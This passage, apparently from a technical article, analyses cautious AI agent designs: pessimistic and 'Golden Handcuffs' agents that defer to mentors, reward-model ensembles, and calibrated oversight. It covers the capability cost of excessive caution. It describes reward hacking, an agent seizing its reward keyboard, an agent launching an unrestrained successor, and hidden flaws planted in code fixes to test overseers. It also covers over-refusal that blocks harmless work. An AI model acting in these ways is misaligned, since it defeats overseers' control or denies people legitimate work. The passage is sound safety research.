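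Before acting, the agent decides whether to ask the mentor. It draws one world model at random from its posterior, along with one model of how the mentor behaves, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. It asks the mentor when that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when its worst-case value is zero.

Suppose the agent keeps all three models and is sure that the mentor would migrate in stages. Its own worst-case value is 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it draws model 1, the mentor's plan is worth 0.75, or 0.35 more. With a margin spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent then has a 17.5 percent chance of asking. The chance is 12.5 percent with model 2 and zero with model 3. Overall, it asks about 16 percent of the time.

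If the agent asks and the mentor migrates the records safely, the agent learns what it could not have learned from the logs. If the records contain the hidden fault, the migration ruins the schedule just as it would if the agent had chosen it. Deferring gives the risky decision to someone who may know more, but it doesn't make the migration safer.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the chance of the agent asking the mentor falls to zero. They can't say how long this takes. The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails ½. For any β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

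### Why it respects precedent

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. With β close enough to 1, the agent probably never takes an action that causes such an event for the first time. The designer doesn't have to define the event, only to set a limit on how much computation it would take to recognize it. The proof has five steps:

1. Call the true world model μ. Imagine another world, μ_E, that behaves exactly like μ until the event happens, after which all reward stops forever. A program for μ_E only has to run μ and check for the event, so a broad enough list of models includes both.
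2. Until the event happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so data can't change the odds between them. If μ_E started with c times the prior of μ, it still has c times the posterior.
3. The posterior of μ rarely falls far. As with the guardrail's guarantee, the chance that it ever drops to a fraction f of its prior is at most f.
4. The models the agent leaves out have a combined posterior below 1 − β. As long as μ_E has a posterior above 1 − β, the agent must have kept it.
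5. With μ_E in the set, any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks an action with a positive worst-case value or, if there isn't one, asks the mentor.

The agent can therefore fail only if the posterior of μ falls to (1 − β)/c. If w is the prior of μ, the chance of this is at most (1 − β)/(c × w).

Suppose μ has a prior of 0.01, μ_E has a thousandth of that, and the designer accepts a 1 percent chance of failure. Then 1 − β can be at most 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in ten million, so the agent has to plan for the worst of the models that make up 99.99999 percent of its posterior.

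Supervised work would help with part of this. If the mentor ran the hospital's records for a year and the posterior of μ rose to 0.5, the agent could start from that posterior, and 1 − β could be as high as one in 200,000. But no amount of uneventful experience would change c, because μ_E predicts the same uneventful year.

For the hospital, "the records have moved" is an easy event to recognize. If β is high enough for the theorem to cover this event, the agent probably won't migrate the records before the mentor does. This protects the hospital even from the danger to the pharmacy's software. None of the original three models included that danger, but the agent's list now includes a world in which moving the records ends all reward for no stated reason.

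The agent also has little reason to work towards an unprecedented event, since anything that follows it has no value under μ_E. Cohen and Hutter apply similar reasoning to an agent that isn't sure whether its reward depends on satisfying its operators or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An averaging agent might seize the keyboard to find out, but a pessimistic agent that keeps both models expects little reward from doing so, because the operators would be unhappy. Cohen guesses that preventing this would take a much lower β than the theorem requires to prevent a catastrophe such as everyone's death (michaelcohen, Alignment Forum, 2020).

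The theorem covers events that happen as soon as the agent acts, but an action that looks ordinary today might cause a disaster next month. Taking an action that will probably lead to a disaster is also an immediate event, but recognizing it may take far more computation than the designer allowed for.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar result with an agent that averages over world models. The agent's rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designer sets. Once the agent is used to high rewards, trying something new could raise them only slightly but, as far as it can tell, could lower them a great deal. An ordinary averaging agent also becomes cautious when possible losses are large, but the large loss that makes this agent cautious never actually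 happens.

The agent normally takes the action with the highest expected value. The mentor takes over in two situations:

- **The override.** If the best expected value available is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.
- **Random exploration.** At step t, the agent has a t^(−1/3) chance of handing control to a randomly chosen mentor for a while. These periods become rarer but longer.

Values here are averages per step, with later steps weighted less. If the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. When L is 2 million, a q of one in a million lowers this bound to about −1.

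The safety proof again uses an imagined world. The agent's prior covers every environment that a program could simulate, and each extra bit of program halves a model's probability. The proof takes any model that fits the past and adds a short program that detects some event, then sets every later reward to −L. Until the event happens, the combined model fits the past as well as the original, so the agent can't rule it out and gives it a probability that depends on the length of the added program.

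Suppose the event has just happened for the first time and the added program takes 20 bits. The agent then assigns a probability of about one in a million to receiving −L forever. If L is about 2 million, no action that causes the event can have an expected value above −1. The agent chooses another action if it can, and otherwise the override gives control to a mentor. In general, the agent never causes an event before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event and C is a fixed constant, so each extra bit in K doubles the required L.

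In the hospital, the agent would leave the records alone because doing so is familiar and has a good expected value, not because of the override. The records would move only if a mentor moved them during a period of exploration. The situation would then be new, and if L was high enough, the override would leave a mentor in charge.

One precedent may not be enough for the agent to act without a mentor. It can do so for the nth occurrence of an event only if n × (log₂(n + 1))² is greater than L / 2^(K + C). If L is 1,000 times the minimum for a given event, mentors have to be responsible for at least the first 36 occurrences.

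Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent learns to keep up with the best of its mentors, excluding any it almost never consults. Over T steps, the number of steps at which its prospects are noticeably worse than that mentor's grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for any ε above zero, so the share of such steps shrinks towards zero.

The constants in this result are enormous, though. One term in the proof's bound on the sum of the squared shortfalls is 6(L + 1)² × T^(2/3). No shortfall can exceed 1, so the sum can't exceed T, and the bound is only informative when it is below T. With L at only 1,000, that takes about 2 × 10²⁰ steps. The agent may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

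Exploration also declines slowly. If the agent discounts each later step by 1 percent, mentors still explore about 70 percent of the time after a million steps, and about 4 percent after a trillion. Ebtekar and Cohen chose this exploration schedule to make the proof work. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on how often mentors explore, so a designer could try a faster schedule without losing it.

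### Worst case or average

Both agents avoid unprecedented events for nearly the same reason: past data can't rule out that the agent will stop receiving rewards once something new happens. They differ in how they turn that possibility into caution.

| | Pessimistic agent | Golden Handcuffs agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a plan | Lowest across the most probable models | Average over all models, some with rewards of −L |
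| More cautious when | β is closer to 1 | L is larger |
| Requirement for avoiding a new event | 1 − β is at most c × w × the accepted chance of failure | L is at least 2^(K + C) |
| Safety guarantee | Holds with high probability | Holds with certainty |
| Performance | Eventually matches one mentor, at an unknown rate | Eventually matches the best of several, at a known rate |

The Golden Handcuffs requirement doesn't include the prior of the true model, which helps when the true model is complicated and has a tiny prior. Otherwise the two requirements are similar. If the pessimistic agent's prior also halves with each extra bit, then c roughly halves with each bit it takes to recognize the event, and 1 − β has to shrink at the same rate as L has to grow.

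This resemblance suggests that the choice between averaging and the worst case can matter less than the choice of prior. The LessWrong post *Take over my project* proposes that an agent averaging with a universal prior of this kind should end up planning much like a worst-case agent. Its author had notes towards a proof of a weak version but abandoned the project. The Golden Handcuffs theorem supports the idea for new events, as long as the designer adds the −L.

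The two agents can still behave differently. Suppose 1,000 far-fetched models each have a probability of one in ten million, and each predicts a different disaster from the same plan. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.999 may leave out all of them, because their combined probability is only one in 10,000. A Golden Handcuffs agent with L = 1,000,000 includes them all. If each disaster means a reward of −L forever, the models together lower the plan's value by about 100.

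With familiar risks, the pessimistic agent can instead be the more cautious of the two. Suppose mentors have migrated records at so many hospitals that migrating is no longer new, but the agent still assigns a 5 percent probability to a hidden fault in this hospital's records. The fault would reduce the value of migrating to 0, not −L. The Golden Handcuffs agent then migrates now, like any averaging agent with the original table. A pessimistic agent with β above 0.95 still prefers to leave the records alone. A designer who wants protection from known dangers as well as new ones would need the worst-case rule or a separate guardrail.

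### Why neither agent is ready to use

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly, because its prior covers every environment that a program could simulate. Limiting the prior to models that run quickly would make the calculation possible but still extremely slow, and the pessimistic agent has the same difficulty. In a forum post, Cohen suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary that searches for a simple model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad, but warns that such shortcuts might invalidate the safety results. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks already favour simple explanations roughly as their prior does, so that developers could adapt existing training methods, but they haven't tested this.

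Developers already use a simpler restraint, penalizing a language model during training for straying too far from a trusted policy. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can become unreliable when the trusted policy is only a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do. By contrast, the Golden Handcuffs agent is guaranteed never to take an action that all its mentors would rule out, provided that short programs can describe the mentors and L is high enough.

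Both agents also avoid unprecedented outcomes whether they are good or bad. A cure for a disease is as unprecedented as a new way of causing one, and nothing in the imagined worlds distinguishes them. The agents won't reach an outcome that takes more skill than any mentor has, provided the outcome is simple enough to recognize. They can still improve on their mentors in familiar situations, as the coin example shows, and Cohen and Hutter argue informally that people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99 percent certain. But Cohen doubts that the pessimistic agent would be very useful if β were high enough to make us confident that it was safe. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, notes that such an agent might always defer.

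A designer can't easily tell the agent to avoid only the bad events. A precise description of harm might take thousands of bits, and even 100 bits would require an L of more than 10³⁰. Covering a simple event that always comes before the harm, such as moving the records, is much easier, but it also blocks every safe migration. Each mentor action also sets precedents at several levels of detail. After a mentor migrates one hospital, "records have moved" is no longer new, while "records have moved at a hospital whose pharmacy reads them" may still be new. The agent treats the second event with caution only if β or L is high enough to cover the longer description.

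The guarantees also assume safe mentors. A mentor has to know a safe action when asked, but doesn't have to recognize every dangerous plan the agent might invent. Many other designs demand more, because a person has to watch the agent and spot each mistake in time. The mentor's job can still be hard, because the mentor takes over in whatever situation the agent has created. A doctor who would never have let the booking system fall behind may not know what to do with a backlog of 10,000 appointments. If a mentor causes a disaster, it also sets a precedent, and the theorems then require a higher β or L to rule out the agent repeating it. For the Golden Handcuffs agent, ruling out a second occurrence requires an L about five times as large as ruling out the first.

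A mentor's time is also expensive, and neither agent's objective includes that cost. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tests agents that ask for help in CoinRun, a video game that researchers use to study goal misgeneralization. The paper leaves the cost of help out of the agent's reward because that cost varies so much between applications. It reports how performance changes with the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

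Finally, the agent might build a successor without the same restraint. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a mentor who takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor. If no mentor has ever launched another AI agent, a high enough L should prevent the original from being the first to do so. But if the hospital's mentors routinely launch agents for billing or appointment reminders, there is already a precedent, and the agent would need a more detailed description to tell a dangerous successor from an ordinary one.

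## What caution costs in capability

If every plausible world model can veto an action, a single wrong model can block a harmless one, and this happens more often as the number of models grows. Suppose each model has a 5 percent chance of wrongly rating a harmless action unsafe, and these errors are independent. The probability that all n models rate the action safe is then 0.95ⁿ.

| Models with a veto | Chance that a harmless action goes ahead |
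|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

False alarms are a much bigger problem in long tasks. If the hospital's agent has to take 20 harmless actions in a row, and 10 models check each one with a 5 percent false alarm rate per model, it finishes about once in 28,500 attempts. For it to finish nine times out of ten, each model's false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05 percent.

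Averaging errs in the other direction by allowing some harmful actions, as it did with the committee of twenty experts. If one of 50 equally weighted models correctly predicts certain harm and the rest predict none, the average is 2 percent, and a guardrail with a 5 percent threshold allows the action. This guardrail still raises false alarms. If every model that wrongly predicts harm predicts it with certainty, three such models push the average above 5 percent, which would happen for 46 percent of harmless actions. A 10 percent threshold would reduce that to 4 percent, but the guardrail would then allow a harmful action unless at least six models predicted the harm.

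### Models that share mistakes

These figures change a great deal if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose all 50 models wrongly flag the same 4 percent of harmless actions as harmful, perhaps because they were trained on the same flawed manual, and each independently flags about 1 percent of the rest. Each model still has a false alarm rate of 5 percent, but a harmless action now escapes a veto 57 percent of the time instead of 8 percent.

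Shared mistakes also explain how a guardrail that averages can miss a real danger. If each of the 50 models had an independent 70 percent chance of detecting the danger, about 35 would detect it, and the average would be far above 5 percent. If 49 miss it, they almost certainly share a blind spot. Adding 50 more models with that blind spot would halve the correct model's weight to 1 percent, but that model could still veto the action. If every model has the blind spot, neither rule helps. Correlated mistakes therefore reduce both the capability lost to a veto and the protection it provides.

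Language models share many of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that when nine models judged 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, averaging all nine reduces random error only as much as averaging 2.18 independent judges would, using the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) for n judges with correlation ρ. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

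Using more varied judges helps only somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges provide as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt or the training seed doesn't remove the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Improving every model in the plausible set may therefore reduce false alarms but also leave fewer models that disagree when the others are wrong.

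### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers have compared averaging with cautious rules most directly on *reward models*, neural networks that learn from people's comparisons to predict how good an answer is. Training a language model to score well on a reward model improves its answers at first, but eventually it finds answers that score well without being good. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or overoptimization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a similar problem with world models, where an agent that plans with one overconfident model finds "false treasures" that don't exist.

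Developers can score each answer with an *ensemble* of several reward models, but they must then decide whether to rely on the worst case or the average, the same question that a set of plausible world models raises. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. They used a large reward model in place of human judges to measure true quality, and trained five small reward models on its preferences. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. A language model generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the ensemble was used to pick one.

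Caution improved the results in Coste and colleagues' experiments. With noisy labels, the ensembles raised the true quality of the chosen answers by up to about 75 percent over a single reward model. Averaging still led to some reward hacking in that setting, while the two cautious rules did not. When the researchers trained the language model on the scores instead of just picking from its answers, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for straying from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

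A more recent comparison found almost no difference between the rules. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. Selecting by the average score gave a correct answer to 12 problems, while selecting by the lowest score or with the variance penalty gave 13 each. The best single judge got 9. But the test could easily have missed a modest advantage, because the small model that wrote the answers solved only 3 percent of the problems.

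*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reduces reward hacking by bringing the combined score closer to the true reward. Afrin and Shihab show that errors shared by all the judges limit this improvement. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and a part u of its own. With J judges, the error of the average has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J. If Var(c) and Var(u) are both 1, using five judges instead of one reduces the variance from 2 to 1.2, but no number of judges can reduce it below 1.

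The cautious rules also offer little protection against an error that all the judges share. An answer that exploits the error gets a high score from every judge, so its lowest score is high and there is little disagreement to penalize. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect the shared error from the judges' scores alone. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the average score from four evaluators kept earning more reward after its accuracy on maths problems had started to fall.

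The three rules are also closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them all from one formula, which gives an answer the score

−β ln E[e^(−r/β)],

where r is the reward and E is the average over the ensemble. This ranks answers just as the smooth ambiguity model does with θ = 1/β. The score approaches the average when β is very large and the lowest reward when β is close to 0. In between, it is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β. Suppose eight reward models give an answer 10 points and two give it 0, so that the average is 8 and the variance is 16.

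| β | Exact score | Average minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −8.0 |

At β = 0.5, the variance penalty puts the answer 8 points below the lowest score from any of the ten models, which no weighting of them could produce. A designer who wants that much caution would do better to use the exact formula or the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as a default for small ensembles, which contain too little information to estimate the distribution in more detail. They consider the lowest score suitable if the reward model could be wrong by any amount, and the average good enough if a strong penalty already keeps the language model close to its original behaviour.

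### Why pessimism can help with fixed data

Pessimism can make an agent more capable when it has to learn from existing records and can't test its plans. Suppose its estimate of each plan's value is off by at most u, which is small for plans that resemble the records and large for others. An agent that picks the plan with the highest estimate tends to pick one with a large u, because of the optimizer's curse. A pessimistic agent subtracts u from each estimate before comparing plans.

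Write V for a plan's true value and V̂ for the estimate. If the pessimistic agent picks plan a, then for any other plan b,

V(a) ≥ V̂(a) − u(a) ≥ V̂(b) − u(b) ≥ V(b) − 2u(b).

The first and last steps use the limit on the errors, and the middle step holds because the agent preferred a. The agent therefore falls short of any plan by at most twice the possible error in that plan's estimate. It does nearly as well as the best plan that the records cover well, however poorly they cover the rest. An agent that picks the plan with the highest estimate can fall short by u(a) + u(b), and the plan a that it picks is likely to have a large error.

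For example, suppose a familiar plan is worth 70 and its estimate is off by at most 2. A hundred untried plans are worth 50 each, and their estimates are off by up to 40. One of them will probably look worth nearly 90, so an agent that trusts its estimates picks that plan and gets 50. A pessimistic agent scores that plan at nearly 50 and the familiar plan at 66 or more, so it picks the familiar plan and gets 70. But if one of the untried plans were worth 85, the pessimistic agent would probably miss it, since it would choose that plan only if the estimate were at least 21 points too high.

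This advantage depends on the data being fixed. An agent that can try plans safely soon discovers when it has overrated one, but it never discovers that it has underrated a plan it avoids.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) prove a similar theorem in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* for reward models trained on N human comparisons. The theorem concerns policies that sample several answers and pick the one that some reward model scores highest. The data cover such a policy if a reward model that fits the comparisons well can't be badly wrong about it. With high probability, the pessimistic policy falls short of any covered policy by at most an amount that shrinks as 1/√N, so four times as much data halves the bound. The theorem assumes realizability, here meaning that the true reward is among the reward models considered. If rewards range from −R to R, the bound also contains the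 factor (1 + e^R)², which is about 14 when R is 1 and over 22,000 when R is 5.

Xu and colleagues also trained a neural network to be pessimistic in this way. They adjusted an ordinary reward model so that it still predicted people's comparisons but gave low scores to the answers it would otherwise have rated highest. They then trained small language models to write summaries and measured how often a larger model rated their summaries above human-written ones.

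| Reward model | With a penalty for straying | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Pessimism prevented a collapse when there was no penalty for straying from the original model. But the ordinary reward model did almost as well with the penalty, so pessimism mainly replaced one form of caution with another. Using both pessimism and the penalty lowered the result by about 5 points.

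Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, varied the amount of pessimism used to pick one of 512 answers to each school maths problem. They trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features for typical answers, and used its errors to penalise unusual ones. Accuracy rose from 71.2 to 81.0 percent as the weight on the penalty rose from 0 to 0.8. It fell slightly, to 79.8 percent, when they chose answers by the penalty alone.

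The best amount of pessimism depended on how well the reward model worked. On a set of harder, unfamiliar tasks, the reward model alone picked correct answers 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for the reward model and penalty combined and 22.1 percent for the penalty alone. Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model's top-ranked answer was wrong and also lacked the required format, which the penalty would treat as unusual.

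Chris Gaskett found in 2003 that extreme pessimism did more harm than good in reinforcement learning. He proposed a milder rule that values the next state by a mixture of the best and worst actions available there. Even a small weight on the worst action has a large effect over many steps. If the worst action at each step is worth 0 and gets a weight of 10 percent, a ten-step plan worth 100 is valued at only 35. Early caution may also fail to last. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report more reward hacking after more conservative initial training, though they tried only three settings.

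### Adjusting caution to results

A designer can also let the agent's record determine how cautious it should be. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), several overseers score each proposed action and a safe fallback. An action's penalty Δ is the total difference between its scores and the fallback's. The agent takes the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is its own estimate of the action's value and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

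After each action, λ changes by η(ℓ − α). Here ℓ is 1 if the action broke a rule and 0 if it didn't, α is the violation rate the designer will accept, and η controls the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions therefore cancel one violation, which keeps the long-run violation rate near one in 20.

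Overman and Bayati prove that after T actions the violation rate is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T,

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is high enough that the agent always takes the fallback. If λ₀ is 0, λ̄ is 3 and η is 0.3, the second term is 11/T, or 11 percentage points after 100 actions and 1.1 after 1,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. However, the fallback must never break the rule, and the overseers must be able to tell every other action apart from it.

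The experiment tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each one, a coding agent wrote three fixes with different amounts of effort, and it had an even chance of being told to include a hidden flaw in the most thorough one. The quickest fix was the fallback, and ten calls to a weaker model served as the overseers.

| Rule | Flawed fixes accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quickest fix | 0% | 12.0% |
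| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets closely but greatly reduced capability. With a 5 percent target, the agent gained only 2.3 of the 17 points that separate the two extremes. Much of that loss occurs because overseers can't reliably recognize a flawed fix. If flaws made no difference to how often the thorough fixes worked, a perfect overseer could accept the clean ones, use the quickest fix otherwise, and solve about 19.7 percent of the problems with no flawed fixes. The penalty also counts differences in either direction, so an action that the overseers consider much better than the fallback gets a large penalty too.

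Caution reduced capability much less in a text adventure game where players can gain by lying or stealing. With a target violation rate of 15 percent, the agent broke ethical rules on 12.7 percent of its steps and earned an average reward of 55.5. An unconstrained agent broke them on 21.5 percent of steps and earned 54.0, a difference in reward that is within the variation between runs. Always taking the safest action reduced the reward to 35.0.

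Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It becomes more cautious only after a violation, and at the hospital the first violation could be the ruined schedule. It also becomes a little less cautious after every safe action, even if that action provides no evidence about a migration nobody has tried.

### What determines the price

Caution gives up little value when the fallback is good. If the hospital's old system were worth 90 points under every model instead of 40, leaving the records alone would give up at most 10 points. If the old system were worth only 10, a maximin agent would migrate in stages, because that plan is worth at least 20. The fallback in the software test was poor, solving fewer than half as many problems as the most thorough fixes.

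Being able to undo mistakes reduces the need for caution, but some rules still recommend the cautious option. Suppose the hospital can reverse either kind of migration, so that both are worth 35 under model 3. Maximin still recommends leaving the records alone, which forgoes a possible gain of 60 points to avoid a possible loss of 5. Minimax regret now favours migrating everything at once, because that plan's largest regret falls from 40 to 5.

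The number of plausible models matters less if the agent can check whether their alarms are false. With 50 models and a false alarm rate of 5 percent each, a harmless action sets off 2.5 false alarms on average and passes all 50 models only 8 percent of the time. If the agent can run tests on a copy of the records that rule out nine in ten false alarms, each model's rate falls to 0.5 percent, and a harmless action passes all 50 models 78 percent of the time. Without such tests, excessive caution can last indefinitely, as it did for the infra-Bayesian agent that kept avoiding the better arm in safe worlds.

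Even with these tests, an agent that needs approval for 20 steps would finish less than 1 percent of its tasks. If only two of the steps are irreversible and the veto covers only those, it would finish 61 percent. Limiting the veto this way is probably the most a designer can do to preserve capability, but it depends on knowing which steps are irreversible. Moving the records may be irreversible even though the hospital has a backup, because restoring the backup won't repair the pharmacy's files if the pharmacy's software damages them when it can't find the records.

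### Pressure to use a bolder agent

An agent that refuses too often may not stay in use. The hospital could switch off the agent's guardrail or buy a less cautious agent from another company, and the cautious design would then protect nobody. Cohen's description of the pessimistic agent gives some reason to expect this. In Cohen and Hutter's design, a more pessimistic agent makes more observations before it starts acting, and Cohen expects it would also be less likely to do better than a person.

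A less cautious agent could be safer overall if a hospital is less likely to replace it with a riskier one. Suppose a very cautious agent has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, a moderate one has a 1 percent chance and a bold one has a 5 percent chance. If the hospital has a 50 percent chance of replacing the very cautious agent with the bold one, the overall annual risk is 2.55 percent. If it has only a 10 percent chance of replacing the moderate agent with the bold one, the overall annual risk is 1.4 percent.

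The hospital's experience would lead it to favour the bold agent. With the cautious agent, staff would see blocked actions every day, but the bold agent would cause a disaster only about once in 20 years. A hospital that had used the bold agent for five years would have a 77 percent chance of having seen no disaster, and might conclude that the caution had been unnecessary.

However, this argument depends on how likely replacement is, which people can change. If regulators required every hospital's agent to meet the same safety standard, hospitals could not switch to a bold agent, and the very cautious agent would again be the safest choice. Insurers could have a similar effect by charging more for bold agents, if they could estimate the risk before a disaster. A company can also use the argument to excuse almost any reduction in safety, because it can usually point to a bolder competitor.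 It should at least have to show that customers are leaving because of the caution, and that it has already tried less drastic remedies such as better tests, a better fallback, or a veto that covers only irreversible steps.
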